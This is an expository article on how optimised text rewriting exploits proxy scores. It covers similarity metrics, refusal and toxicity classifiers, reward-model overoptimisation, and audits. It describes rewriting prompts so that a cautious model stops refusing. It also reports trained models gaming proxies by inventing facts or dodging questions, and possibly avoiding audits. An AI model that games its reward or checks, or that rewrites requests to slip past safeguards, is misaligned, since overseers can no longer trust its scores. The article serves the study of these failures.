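# How optimised text rewriting exploits similarity metrics and refusal classifiers

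## Rewriting text to satisfy automatic scores

Automatic text rewriting changes a text in some chosen respect and otherwise preserves its meaning. A rewriter might simplify a sentence for children, remove the insults from a forum post, or rephrase a search query so that it returns the right documents. The input is the source, x, and the output is the rewrite, y.

Many rewriters produce candidate texts, score them with other programs, and use the scores to choose which candidates to keep or which habits to reinforce. Human readers would judge better, but they are too slow and expensive to read every candidate, so developers use proxies, which are automatic scores that stand in for the properties people want. One common proxy is a pass score, which measures whether a classifier accepts the rewrite or whether a model given the rewrite responds without refusing. Another is a similarity metric,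 which measures how alike two texts are and is used to check that the rewrite keeps the original meaning. Both make mistakes, and a program that searches hard for high scores will tend to find rewrites that wrongly receive them.

### The loop

In *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO*, Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available language model, to write harder test sentences for translation systems. These systems now do so well on the standard sentences that the tests no longer separate good systems from better ones, and the group wanted harder sentences without paying people to write them. The model receives an English text from WMT25, the 2025 edition of a yearly translation competition, with an instruction to make it harder to translate while keeping its meaning, and writes several candidates. Two translation systems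 translate each candidate into Italian, and a third program estimates the quality of the translations. Other programs check the candidate's grammar, length and similarity to the source. A weighted sum combines these results into one score per candidate, and a training algorithm adjusts the model so that candidates like the high scorers become more likely.

After 2,000 training steps, the model's rewrites lowered the average estimated translation quality on WMT25 from 0.63 to 0.48. With the instruction but no training, the same model left it at 0.64. Some of this drop is clearly real, because ten native German speakers gave translations of the originals 57 out of 100 and translations of the rewrites 41, in a language that the training reward did not use. They also rated the English for grammar and naturalness, but not for whether the rewrites kept the meaning of the originals.

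Automatic scores can also steer rewriting one text at a time, without further training. *ylmmcl at Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025* (2025) describes an entry to a shared task on removing toxic language. An already trained model rewrites the toxic sentence, and a classifier estimates the probability that the result is toxic. If that probability is above 0.5, the model rewrites the sentence again.

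### What people use it for

Researchers rewrite text to satisfy automatic scores for several purposes, including making translation tests harder. Detoxification is probably the most studied. *Text Detoxification* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents it as an alternative to deleting posts, since it removes the insult but keeps the writer's stance. *Sentence Simplification with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang and Lapata, 2017) uses scores because models that learn only from pairs of complex and simple sentences tend to copy the source nearly unchanged. Search differs slightly because a rewritten query only needs to find the right documents. *SAGE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses no similarity term and scores each query by how high the relevant documents rank in the first ten results. Its best variant raised that score from 0.663 to 0.696 on HotpotQA, a set of questions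 that need more than one document to answer.

People who maintain text classifiers also use rewriters to test whether a small rewording changes a label. A spam filter is unreliable if swapping one word for a synonym gets spam past it. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) applies the idea to language models that refuse too readily. A rewriter makes a harmless request look more alarming while still asking for the same information, and the test is whether the model still answers.

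One remedy for false refusals also involves rewriting. In *Beyond Over-Refusal*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) gave four models 340 safe prompts containing alarming words and read the answers by hand. DeepSeek-R1 wholly or partly refused 3.9 per cent of them, and DeepSeek-Coder 21.1 per cent. Rephrasing the prompt was one of three remedies they tried, none of which requires retraining the model. Together, the remedies substantially raised the share of safe prompts that got an answer, though the group warns that they may also weaken protection against unsafe ones. These models are now old, but false refusals are still a problem, and *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) examines how the responses used in safety training contribute to them.

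*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) illustrates benign prompts that look toxic with a standard example, "How to kill a python process", where killing a process means ending a running program. XSTest, a benchmark described in *CourtGuard* (2026), pairs safe prompts of this type with unsafe ones that share the alarming words. In *Think Before Refusal* (2025), a Llama-2-7B model with ordinary instruction training refused to answer the question, saying it could not help with illegal or harmful activities. After being trained to reflect on a query before responding, the same model explained how to do it.

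Suppose, then, that a user asks a cautious model "How do I kill a Python process that will not stop?", gets a refusal, and hands the question to a rewriter. Three of its candidates might be:

- a copy with one comma added: "How do I kill a Python process, that will not stop?"
- a faithful rewrite: "How do I force a hung Python process to terminate?"
- a reversed rewrite: "How do I stop a Python process from being killed?"

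A person can see immediately that only the faithful rewrite works. The copy keeps the wording that caused the trouble, and the reversed rewrite is a question about how to protect the process that the user wants to end. But a program that counts shared words scores the reversed rewrite higher than the faithful one, because it has seven of the source's eleven words, or eight if "killed" counts as "kill", while the faithful rewrite has six.

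### The basic objective

Most of these systems maximise some version of

r(x, y) = pass(y) + λ · sim(x, y)

Here r is the reward, the single number that the optimiser is designed to increase, and pass(y) is the pass score. In detoxification, a safety classifier (a model that labels text as harmful, toxic or acceptable) scores the rewrite, and pass(y) is the probability it assigns to "acceptable". For the Python question, the rewrite goes to the cautious model, and a refusal scorer (a rule or model that decides whether a response declines the request) sets pass(y) to 1 if the cautious model answers and 0 if it refuses.

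The term sim(x, y) is the similarity metric. It usually compares sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts, by the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 when the lists point the same way and near 0 when they have nothing in common. The weight λ, a number of zero or more that a developer picks beforehand, sets how much similarity counts relative to the pass score. At λ = 0.5, a rewrite that lowers similarity by 0.2 must raise the pass score by 0.1 to keep the same combined score.

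The source x does not appear in pass(y), so when λ is zero, any acceptable text gets the maximum score. "What is the capital of France?" would do as a rewrite of the Python question. Only the similarity term ties the rewrite to its source, and a modest λ ties it loosely. *AMEND* (2026), a detoxification system, criticises weighted sums in general for this reason, since a rewrite that changes the topic entirely can still score fairly well on low toxicity and good fluency.

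Published versions of the score differ in their weights and terms. Yu and colleagues put the weight on the non-toxicity term instead, as λ · NonToxic(y) + Sim(x, y), which ranks candidates in the same order if λ is replaced by 1/λ. *When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?* (2026) splits a total weight of 1 between toxicity reduction and similarity. It uses the sum only to see how rankings change with the weight, explicitly not as a model of human preference or a goal for deployment. Zogaj and colleagues add one term for length and two for grammar, and Zhang and Lapata add one for fluency.

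Test results that Yu and colleagues report suggest that a higher sim score is not always better. On ParaDetox, a collection of toxic sentences with rewrites by people, the human rewrites average 77.3 on the similarity metric. T5, a smaller language model trained on the same collection, averages 88.6, partly because it leaves some of the toxicity in. A classifier passes 63 per cent of T5's output as non-toxic, against 96 per cent of the human rewrites. Removing toxicity lowers similarity somewhat, and the objective does not specify how much it should fall.

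### Three ways to optimise

The simplest method is word-by-word search. It swaps one word in the source for a near neighbour, scores the result, keeps the swap if the reward went up, and repeats until no swap helps. On the Python question, the search might try "end" for "kill". Genetic versions keep a population of variants and make new ones from the best. Vijayaraghavan and Roy (2019), in *Generating Black-Box Adversarial Examples for Text Classifiers Using a Deep Reinforced Model*, criticise one such method for picking words at random, because many of its swaps may not affect the label. Beam search, a recent related method, keeps several partly built texts in play at once. Kalikman and colleagues used it in 2026 to make sentences harder to translate. Methods that only swap words stay close to the source's sentence structure, which limits both the good and bad rewrites they can reach.

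In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n candidates, the scorers rate them all, and the highest-scoring one is kept. *Complexity-Weighted Loss and Diverse Reranking for Sentence Simplification* (Kriz, Sedoc and colleagues, 2019) generates a large, deliberately varied set of simplifications and reranks them for fluency, adequacy and simplicity. *AMEND* also selects among candidates, after discarding those that fall below set levels of similarity and fluency. The model itself doesn't change, and the optimisation pressure comes from increasing n. Adding a candidate can never lower the top score and may raise it, either because the candidate is a better rewrite or because the scorers overrate it.

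Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. The model rewrites a source text and receives a reward, and training then adjusts its probabilities to make high-reward rewrites more likely. What it learns from one source carries over to all the others, including any trick that raises a score. The method needs a baseline, an estimate of the expected reward, because a reward of 0.9 is better than expected for a hard source and worse than expected for an easy one. Zhang and Lapata trained a small regression model to predict the expected reward. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), for some years the usual algorithm for language models, trains a separate network to do this.

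Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without that network. The model writes a group of G candidates for the same source, and the group supplies its own baseline. Each candidate's advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. Take four candidates with rewards of 1.2, 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6. The mean is 0.9 and the standard deviation about 0.22, so the advantages are roughly +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Training makes every word of the first two candidates more likely and every word of the last two less likely. Two brakes keep the model from lurching. Clipping limits how much a single update can gain from changing a word's probability, and a KL penalty charges the model for moving its output probabilities away from those of a reference model, which for Yu and colleagues is the same model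 before reinforcement learning began. The penalty restrains how far the model travels from its starting point. How far a rewrite travels from its source is another matter.

GRPO spread quickly. *OR Else* (2026) recounts that DeepSeek-R1 applied it to reasoning at larger scale, and *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it widely used for training language models. Yu and colleagues believe they were the first to apply it to detoxification.

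GRPO uses only the differences in reward within a group. *Demystifying OPD* (2026) points out that when all the candidates are correct or all are incorrect, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. With the two-part objective, if every candidate for the Python question gets an answer, the pass scores are equal and drop out, so similarity alone decides the ranking. λ drops out as well, because it scales both the differences in reward and the standard deviation they are divided by. In such a group, a tiny λ pushes the model towards the most similar candidate just as hard as a large one. Some variants of GRPO skip the division by the standard deviation, and in those the size of λ still matters.

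### Where the similarity term came from

Two lines of work introduced a similarity term into this kind of objective in 2017. Zhang and Lapata's simplifier, which appeared in March, used a weighted sum of rewards for simplicity, fluency and relevance, which they measured as the cosine similarity between encodings of the source and the rewrite. Relevance had the smallest weight, 0.25, compared with 1 for simplicity.

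*DANCin SEQ2SEQ* (Wong, December 2017) trained a generator to rewrite spam, rewarding it for raising the probability that a filter would label the message as ordinary mail. Wong recognised that a person would still have to call the rewrite spam, because otherwise one could learn nothing about the filter from the change of label. She therefore added a cosine similarity term, computed with a separate model that had not been trained to tell spam from other mail, which she called an impartial judge. She tried weights from 0.5 to 0.95 on the label and put the rest on similarity, so λ in the notation above ranged from 1 down to about 0.05.

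The similarity term did not keep the rewrites close to the original text. At higher label weights, they drifted off topic. Later in training, the generator produced strings of words typical of office email at Enron, whose messages made up the data, and the filter's confidence in these strings outweighed the loss of similarity. Every run broke down into repetition within four passes through the data. The models were small and unstable, and Wong called her results preliminary, but this first test of the similarity term against a classifier already showed its weakness.

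Vijayaraghavan and Roy got better results two years later, with film reviews and news items. Their reward gave a weight of 1 to lowering the classifier's confidence in the true label, 0.5 to similarity of meaning and 0.25 to similarity of spelling. They had first trained their generator on millions of paraphrases and misspellings, and they credit this training for how slowly the text strayed from the original when they lowered the similarity weights close to zero. Workers labelled 100 of the successful rewrites, and 94.6 per cent of their labels matched the original's. They also rated how similar the two texts were, giving an average of 1.9 on a scale from 0 to 3. Vijayaraghavan and Roy conclude that the rewrites preserve meaning, which seems generous, since 1.9 is less than two thirds of the way up the scale and a review can keep its verdict while losing much of its other content.

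## Proxy exploitation and ordinary measurement error

Proxy exploitation occurs when optimisation raises a proxy without a matching rise in the property it stands for. Wong's spam rewriter, with its strings of office vocabulary, is an early example.

Exploitation can be measured by comparing a rewriter before and after optimisation on the same sources. Let ΔP be the change in its average proxy score, and ΔT the change in the property the proxy stands for, as careful human judges would measure it, in the same units. Exploitation is the part of ΔP that ΔT does not match. If a detoxifier's pass rate rises from 60 to 90 per cent, while the share of its rewrites that readers find acceptable rises from 55 to 65 per cent, then 10 of the 30 points are real and 20 are exploitation. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines the capture index as 1 − ΔT/ΔP, which is two thirds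 for this detoxifier. The index is 0 when the whole gain is real, 1 when none of it is, and above 1 when the property gets worse.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition, reserving "reward hacking" for cases where true quality falls while the proxy keeps rising. The wider definition suits rewriting better, because a pass score that rises without any gain in quality misleads the developer even if the rewrites are no worse than before. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), for example, a legal-reasoning model's score on a proxy for surface features rose from −0.5 to +1.7 during training, while its true reward hovered around zero. The proxy was designed to reward surface features, so the experiment shows what near-total exploitation looks like but is little evidence of how common it is.

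The general problem is called Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) traces the modern formulation to a 1996 essay by Keith Hoskin, and its key ideas to earlier work, including Charles Goodhart's 1975 paper on British monetary policy. The law doesn't specify how quickly a measure deteriorates, or whether it becomes uninformative or harmful.

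### Luck, overfitting and deception

A scorer makes mistakes whether or not anyone optimises against it. If a toxicity classifier wrongly passes 2 per cent of the toxic rewrites from an untuned model, that is ordinary measurement error, and a developer who knows the rate can correct the reported average. Exploitation occurs when selection or training makes the texts that the classifier wrongly passes more common.

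A lucky pass is harder to classify. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a cautious model may refuse a question once and answer it the next time. Suppose that, three times in ten, the cautious model answers the copy of the Python question with one comma added. A rewriter that writes only this candidate and checks it once has a 30 per cent chance of a pass. That pass would be misleading, since the model usually refuses the rewrite, but it would be ordinary measurement error because no optimisation took place. Over many sources, the lucky passes and unlucky refusals average out.

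Now suppose the system submits the same copy up to ten times and records a pass if any attempt succeeds. The chance of a recorded pass rises from 30 per cent to 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97 per cent. The text's real chance of getting an answer has not changed, so the whole rise is exploitation. The same lucky pass can therefore be ordinary measurement error in one system and exploitation in another, and nobody can tell which by reading the text. Scoring the chosen rewrite again on fresh samples does help to identify lucky passes, because a lucky rewrite falls back to about three passes in ten, while one that benefits from a persistent flaw in the scorer keeps scoring well.

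Overfitting to a test set is closely related to proxy exploitation. Gao and colleagues regard it as a special case of Goodhart's law, in which the proxy is the score on a finite set of examples. An overfitted rewriter does well on the sources its developer tuned it on and badly on new ones, so testing it on new sources can reveal the problem even with the same scorer. A rewriter that exploits a flaw in the scorer can do just as well on new sources, because the flaw is still there. Detecting this requires a different judge.

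Proxy exploitation does not require an intention to deceive. Best-of-n selection does not change the model, yet the texts it selects can exploit the scorer thoroughly. Gao and colleagues classed active manipulation of the proxy separately, as adversarial, and did not think their models were capable of it. Wang and colleagues searched their models' outputs for text addressed to the grader and found no true instance, although much of the gain in proxy score was not matched by a gain in what the proxy was meant to measure.

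### How search multiplies false passes

If each candidate passes with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of K candidates passes is

1 − (1 − p)^K

The chance of at least one pass grows quickly with the number of tries, even when p is small. Suppose that 0.5 per cent of a rewriter's candidates are sound, and that the scorer passes all of these and 2 per cent of the unsound ones. (These rates are invented; measured ones for refusal scorers come later.) The chance that a single try passes is then 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.02 = 0.0249, or about 2.5 per cent, but fifty tries produce at least one pass 72 per cent of the time.

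Only 0.005/0.0249 of the passes, about one in five, are sound. A system that makes up to fifty tries and returns the first pass will return a sound rewrite 14 per cent of the time, a false pass 57 per cent of the time, and nothing the remaining 28 per cent of the time. With a single try, it would return a false pass only 2 per cent of the time, even though the scorer is equally accurate in both cases.

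The problem arises because sound candidates are rare. If 20 per cent of candidates were sound, 93 per cent of those passed by the same scorer would be sound. In a mixed collection, easy sources pass early, so the sources still without a pass after many tries are mostly hard ones, where a pass is more likely to be false. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan found this pattern in programming (*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, 2024). They had language models write solutions until one passed a limited set of tests, then checked the passing solutions against a much larger set. Weaker models produced false passes at higher rates. Resampling cannot change how often a passing solution is correct, so some weak models could never match a single attempt by a stronger one, however many tries they had.

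Stroebl and colleagues also assigned a penalty to each false pass, and found that the best number of tries was often below ten, even with no penalty for computation. It could be zero when the model was weak and the penalty was high. The invented rewriter is one of these cases if a false pass does as much harm as a sound rewrite does good. Each returned text is then worth about 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, so the developer should not run it. The models in the experiment are now old, but this arithmetic depends only on the error rates and the penalties.

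So far the system has returned any candidate that passes. Choosing the one with the highest score could give worse results, because above the pass mark a higher score may mean a less sound rewrite. For example, a faithful rewrite of an angry post keeps some of the anger, so a toxicity classifier may mark it down slightly, while an empty pleasantry gets a perfect score. The table shows the share of returned rewrites that are sound in the invented case when the system picks a passing candidate at random and when it picks the one with the highest score.

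| Tries | Chance of any pass | Random pass | Top score, if false passes outscore sound ones | Top score, if sound passes outscore false ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 50 | 72% | 20% | 12% | 31% |
| 200 | 99% | 20% | 1% | 64% |

If a system returns a random rewrite from those that pass, more tries don't change the quality of the returned texts. If it returns the highest-scoring rewrite, more tries make the returned texts much better or much worse, depending on how the score ranks the rewrites that pass. Developers rarely check this ranking.

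Even a scorer with no systematic bias overrates the texts it scores highest. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is usually someone who overestimated the item's value. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, the true quality of best-of-n output keeps rising, keeps falling, or changes direction exactly once as n grows. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) attributes the common pattern of a rise followed by a fall to unusual texts. A small n yields mostly typical responses, which the scorer rates fairly accurately, while a large n also yields unusual ones that the scorer's training did not cover.

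One remedy is to pick a candidate at random, with better odds for higher scores, so that no single overrated candidate decides the outcome. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this on models that control robots, with 75 candidate actions at a time. In one test condition, the share of tasks completed safely rose modestly, from 48.7 to 53.0 per cent. The method still depends on the same scorer.

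### Gao and colleagues' curves

The 2022 study by Gao and colleagues remains the usual starting point for measuring how true quality changes under optimisation. Human judgements at every stage would have cost too much, so the group instead used a reward model, a network that predicts which of two responses a person would prefer. They treated the scores from this 6-billion-parameter "gold" model as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as the better one, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimised GPT-3 models against a proxy, by best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score, which the optimiser never used.

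They measured the amount of optimisation by KL divergence, the same quantity that a KL penalty charges for. It is the average, over the optimised model's outputs, of the logarithm of each output's new probability divided by its old one. It starts at zero and grows as the model moves away from its original behaviour. The curves were simplest in terms of its square root, d = √KL:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
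- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score since the start, and the group fitted α and β separately for each method. For best-of-n, α is the initial rate of improvement and β determines how quickly that rate falls. The curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/2β, with a gain of α²/4β, and returns to zero at twice that distance. Doubling β halves both the height of the peak and the distance to it. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the group could optimise harder against them before the gold score fell. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). The group acknowledges that the formula for this curve probably fails very near the start, because its slope there is infinite.

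For best-of-n, the group did not have to estimate the divergence, because a formula gives it:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Deriving it starts with ranking all possible outputs by proxy score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single random output is equally likely to have any rank, and the best of n has rank u with density n·u^(n−1). The average logarithm of that density is log n − (n − 1)/n, and d is its square root. This gives a d of about 1.7 for 50 candidates, 2.4 for 1,000 and 3.2 for 60,000, so going from 1,000 to 60,000 candidates adds only about 30 per cent to the distance. The group chose the shape of the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to 60,000, where it still predicted the gold score well.

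*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) later showed that the formula gives only an upper limit on the divergence. If a model has just two equally likely outputs, the divergence can never exceed log 2, about 0.69, but the formula keeps growing with n. The formula is nearly exact when every output is so improbable that the n candidates are unlikely to include repeats. Long answers usually meet this condition, but a rewriter working on one short question may write the same paraphrase many times, and the formula would then overstate how far selection has shifted its outputs.

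Divergence was also a poor way to compare methods, because reinforcement learning needed far more of it than best-of-n for the same improvement. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. A KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence without improving the gold score, and in effect only stopped training early. The group warned that this result might depend on their training settings, but it is a reason not to expect too much from the penalty in GRPO-trained rewriters.

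The fall in the gold score also rules out random error as the whole explanation. Suppose that the proxy is the gold score plus independent noise, and that both follow a normal distribution. Selecting for a high proxy score then raises the gold score too, by a fixed fraction of the proxy's rise:

Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

With equal variances, half of every gain in the proxy score is real, however strong the optimisation, so the gold score rises less than the proxy score but never falls. In the experiments it did fall, which Gao and colleagues attribute mainly to texts unlike those the proxy was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, a proxy may keep giving higher scores to longer answers well after extra length stops helping.

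These results depend on the gold scorer, which is itself an imperfect stand-in for human judgement. If the gold scorer and the proxy share a mistake, exploiting it raises both scores and looks like real progress. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out the gap between the labels and what people want, and that correlations between reward models might keep the results from transferring to real settings. They also trained their proxies directly on the gold scorer's labels. A similarity metric in a rewriting system has usually not been trained on judgements of whether a rewrite does its job, so its errors may be larger from the start, and the fitted values of α and β should not be applied to it.

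### What later work found

The rise and fall also occurs in methods that train a model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve fits these methods too, using GPT-4's judgements to measure quality. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reports that retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less than the one before.

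Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the curves. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If a proxy learns from M comparisons and the optimiser may move the model by a divergence of K, the achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation extracts nothing more from the data. They tested the dependence on M with a gold scorer of 70 billion parameters, up to 8,192 candidates, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. By their rule, increasing the data five-hundredfold across that range raises the ceiling by only about 40 per cent. The curve fitted very well for their smallest proxy, but so did plain log M, so the evidence for slow growth is much stronger than the evidence for the square root. They have not yet tested the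 rule with human preferences.

Wang and colleagues asked where the unmatched gain comes from. They trained small Qwen and Llama models, of 1 to 2 billion parameters, against proxies from the same two families. The proxies had learned from a shared pool of preference data, and the group matched them for accuracy. The gold score was the average of scores from two larger reward models, and two judge models from an unrelated family agreed with it on about 86 per cent of test pairs. This setup guards against shared mistakes better than a single gold scorer does, though every judge of quality is still a model.

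After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, the capture index was 0.41 and 0.43 for the Qwen models and 0.61 and 0.66 for the Llama models, so between 41 and 66 per cent of the proxy gain was unmatched. The gold score mostly levelled off and hardly fell, which the group attributes to the KL penalty in its training. In one Qwen run, the index was 0.07 at step 50 and 0.39 by the end, so a short pilot would have made the proxy look almost perfectly reliable.

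To measure how much surface habits contributed, Wang and colleagues wrote eight simple programs, each of which deleted one habit, such as heavy formatting, disclaimers or lists of resources, and left the other words alone. They scored the responses before and after. Together, the habits accounted for 6 to 30 per cent of the unmatched gain, depending on the model and proxy. Length accounted for 14 to 30 per cent of it, though this estimate is only a correlation and overlaps with formatting. The habits' share of the whole proxy gain was smaller. For the Qwen model with the Qwen proxy, 41 per cent of the gain was unmatched and the habits explained 30 per cent of that, or about an eighth of the whole gain.

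Much of the rest probably lay in content. When asked about laws, novels and towns that do not exist, models trained against the Qwen proxy invented details 97 to 100 per cent of the time, up from 83 per cent for Qwen and 95 per cent for Llama before training. Training against the Llama proxy cut these rates to 17 and 30 per cent respectively, but it also taught the models to avoid ordinary factual questions, typically by explaining how to look up the answer. The share of these questions left unanswered rose from 10 to 67 per cent for Qwen and from 21 to 98 per cent for Llama. Neither proxy could check facts, and each model learned whichever evasion its proxy scored highly.

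The group then tested audits on the Qwen model with the Qwen proxy. In an audit, the gold score replaces the proxy score for a randomly chosen response, and the model is penalised if the proxy had overrated the response by more than a set tolerance. The group kept the product of the audit rate and the penalty size constant, so rarer audits carried larger penalties. Without audits, the judge models preferred the trained model's responses to those of its starting point 66.6 per cent of the time. Auditing 2 per cent of responses barely changed this figure (67.2 per cent), while auditing 20 per cent raised it to 71.4 per cent. Replacing the proxy with the gold score throughout raised it to 75.7 per cent.

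The 2 per cent audits halved the capture index, from 0.41 to 0.20, but the judges saw almost no improvement. Wang and colleagues relied on the judges here because the gold score also becomes a target once it enters training. They also tried triggering audits when two proxies disagreed by more than a fixed amount, and found slightly more responses than expected just below that threshold. The model could have been learning to avoid audits, but the difference from random audits was small enough to be chance.

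Two common fixes did worse than no fix. A length penalty shortened the responses and lowered the judges' preference rate to 60.4 per cent. Scoring each response by the lower of two scores, from proxies in different families, lengthened the responses and lowered the rate to 61.4 per cent.

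## Similarity scores and sameness of meaning

On ordinary text that nobody has optimised, the common similarity metrics respond strongly to shared words and topics, but often only weakly to small edits that reverse a sentence's meaning.

### How the metrics compute their scores

The oldest metrics count shared words. BLEU, which IBM introduced in 2001 to evaluate machine translation, compares a candidate text with a reference, normally a translation by a person. It counts matching words and matching runs of two, three and four consecutive words. If p_n is the share of the candidate's n-word runs that also occur in the reference, then

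BLEU = B · (p_1 · p_2 · p_3 · p_4)^(1/4)

The factor B penalises short candidates, which could otherwise score well by including only the few words most likely to match the reference. It is 1 when the candidate is longer than the reference and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where c and r are the numbers of words in the candidate and the reference.

Developers seldom have a human-written reference for a rewrite, so they may compare the rewrite with its source instead. Suppose the source is "How do I kill a Python process that will not stop?" The faithful rewrite "How do I force a hung Python process to terminate?" shares 6 of its 10 words, 3 of its 9 two-word runs and 1 of its 8 three-word runs with the source. A rewrite that reverses the meaning, "How do I stop a Python process from being killed?", shares 7 of 10, 4 of 9 and 2 of 8. Neither shares a four-word run with the source, so BLEU gives both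 zero, as often happens with single short sentences. If BLEU counts only runs of up to three words, the faithful rewrite scores 0.26 and the reversed one 0.39.

Another metric, chrF, counts runs of characters instead of words. It combines precision P, the share of the rewrite's runs that occur in the source, with recall R, the share of the source's runs that occur in the rewrite:

chrF = (1 + β²) · P · R / (β² · P + R)

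Language Weaver's *chrF (character n-gram F-score)* lists the usual settings as runs of up to six characters and β = 2, which gives recall more weight than precision. Since "killed" contains "kill", chrF gives it partial credit. This helps in languages with many word endings, but here it raises the reversed rewrite's score.

Metrics based on sentence embeddings compare whole texts at once. If a and b are the embeddings of two texts, their cosine is

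cos(a, b) = Σ a_j · b_j / (√(Σ a_j²) · √(Σ b_j²))

The numerator is large when the two lists have high and low values in the same places, and the denominator removes the effect of the values' overall size. Developers train these models on pairs of texts that should score high, such as a question and a passage that answers it, and on pairs that should score low. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) stresses that the kind of similarity a model learns depends entirely on this training.

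The cosine can take any value from −1 to 1, but *High-Level Text Preprocessing for Semantic Similarity Analysis of Discursive Texts* (2026) notes that scores from such models often fall in a narrow band, because the lists tend to point in broadly similar directions. A cosine of 0.8 may therefore indicate a close paraphrase in one model and a loosely shared topic in another.

*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) compares texts by matching the embeddings of their tokens, which are words or pieces of words, instead of requiring exact word matches. The language model BERT produces each token's embedding, a list of numbers that depends partly on the words around it. The metric computes the cosine between the embeddings of every source token and every rewrite token, then keeps each token's best match. The average best match is R over the source tokens and P over the rewrite tokens,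 and the score is 2PR/(P + R).

BERTScore agreed with human judgements better than existing metrics did on the outputs of 363 translation and image-captioning systems. Some evaluators also use it to make decisions. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023), for example, counts an answer as correct if its BERTScore against a reference answer reaches a set threshold. But BERTScore matches each token to the most similar token in the other text, which largely ignores word order. "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" contain the same words, and their score is below 1 only because each token's list of numbers also depends on the surrounding words.

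BLEURT and COMET are pretrained language models that were trained further on human-rated translations to predict the ratings. BLEURT takes the reference and the candidate as input, and the standard version of COMET also takes the sentence being translated. Such metrics could learn that a missing "not" is a serious error, provided the rated translations contain enough errors of that kind.

### Four relations behind one number

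Two texts can be alike in at least four ways that matter to a rewriter:

| What the texts share | Example |
|---|---|
| Topic | "The museum opens at nine." / "The museum needs a new roof." |
| Wording | "The nurse called the doctor." / "The doctor called the nurse." |
| Proposition | "The lift is broken." / "The elevator is out of order." |
| Request | "Please shut the window." / "It's cold with that window open." |

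Two statements express the same proposition if they are true in exactly the same circumstances. Questions and commands are neither true nor false, so the test is whether the same response would satisfy both. The remark about the cold doesn't mention shutting anything, but a guest who says it to a host is making the same request as one who asks directly. The Python rewriter has to preserve that request, while a search engine can often work with texts that only share a topic.

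The human ratings used to test embeddings put several of these relations on a single scale. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) gives the usual scale, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Texts on different topics get 0, and texts that share only a topic get 0.2. Texts that are roughly equivalent but differ in important information get 0.6, those that differ only in unimportant details get 0.8, and those that are completely equivalent get 1. The scale has no obvious place for "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white", which share a topic and nearly every detail but cannot both be true.

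To test how embedding models score such pairs, Cao used a program to negate sentences from a standard collection of rated pairs, then checked whether each sentence had a higher cosine similarity with its negation or with its original partner. When people had rated the partner's similarity between 0.6 and 0.8, the negation scored higher 52 per cent of the time, averaged over the models. When they had rated it above 0.8, the negation scored higher 23 per cent of the time. The models therefore score a negation about as high as a sentence that differs in a detail or two.

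One of Cao's examples shows how this affects a fixed threshold. People gave "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" a similarity of 0.96. Eight of nine embedding models scored the first sentence closer to its own negation than to this paraphrase, and the ninth scored them equally. One model, gte-base-en-v1.5, gave the paraphrase 0.82 and the negation 0.94. *GSM-SEM* (2026), a framework for generating variants of test problems, filters out near-duplicates at a cosine of 0.85, which it describes as a widely recognised cutoff. With gte-base-en-v1.5, that cutoff would class the negation as a near-duplicate, but not the paraphrase. The same cutoff would mean something different with models from the E5 family, which gave scores between 0.6 and 1 even to pairs that people had rated below 0.2.

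### Why a reversal looks closer than a restatement

Many programs compare cosine similarity with a fixed threshold to drop duplicate documents, reuse stored answers, mark answers as correct, or check that a rewritten instruction still means the same. Frias (2026) audited such checks in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*. Nine of the eleven candidates Frias read worked this way, with thresholds from 0.30 to 0.95.

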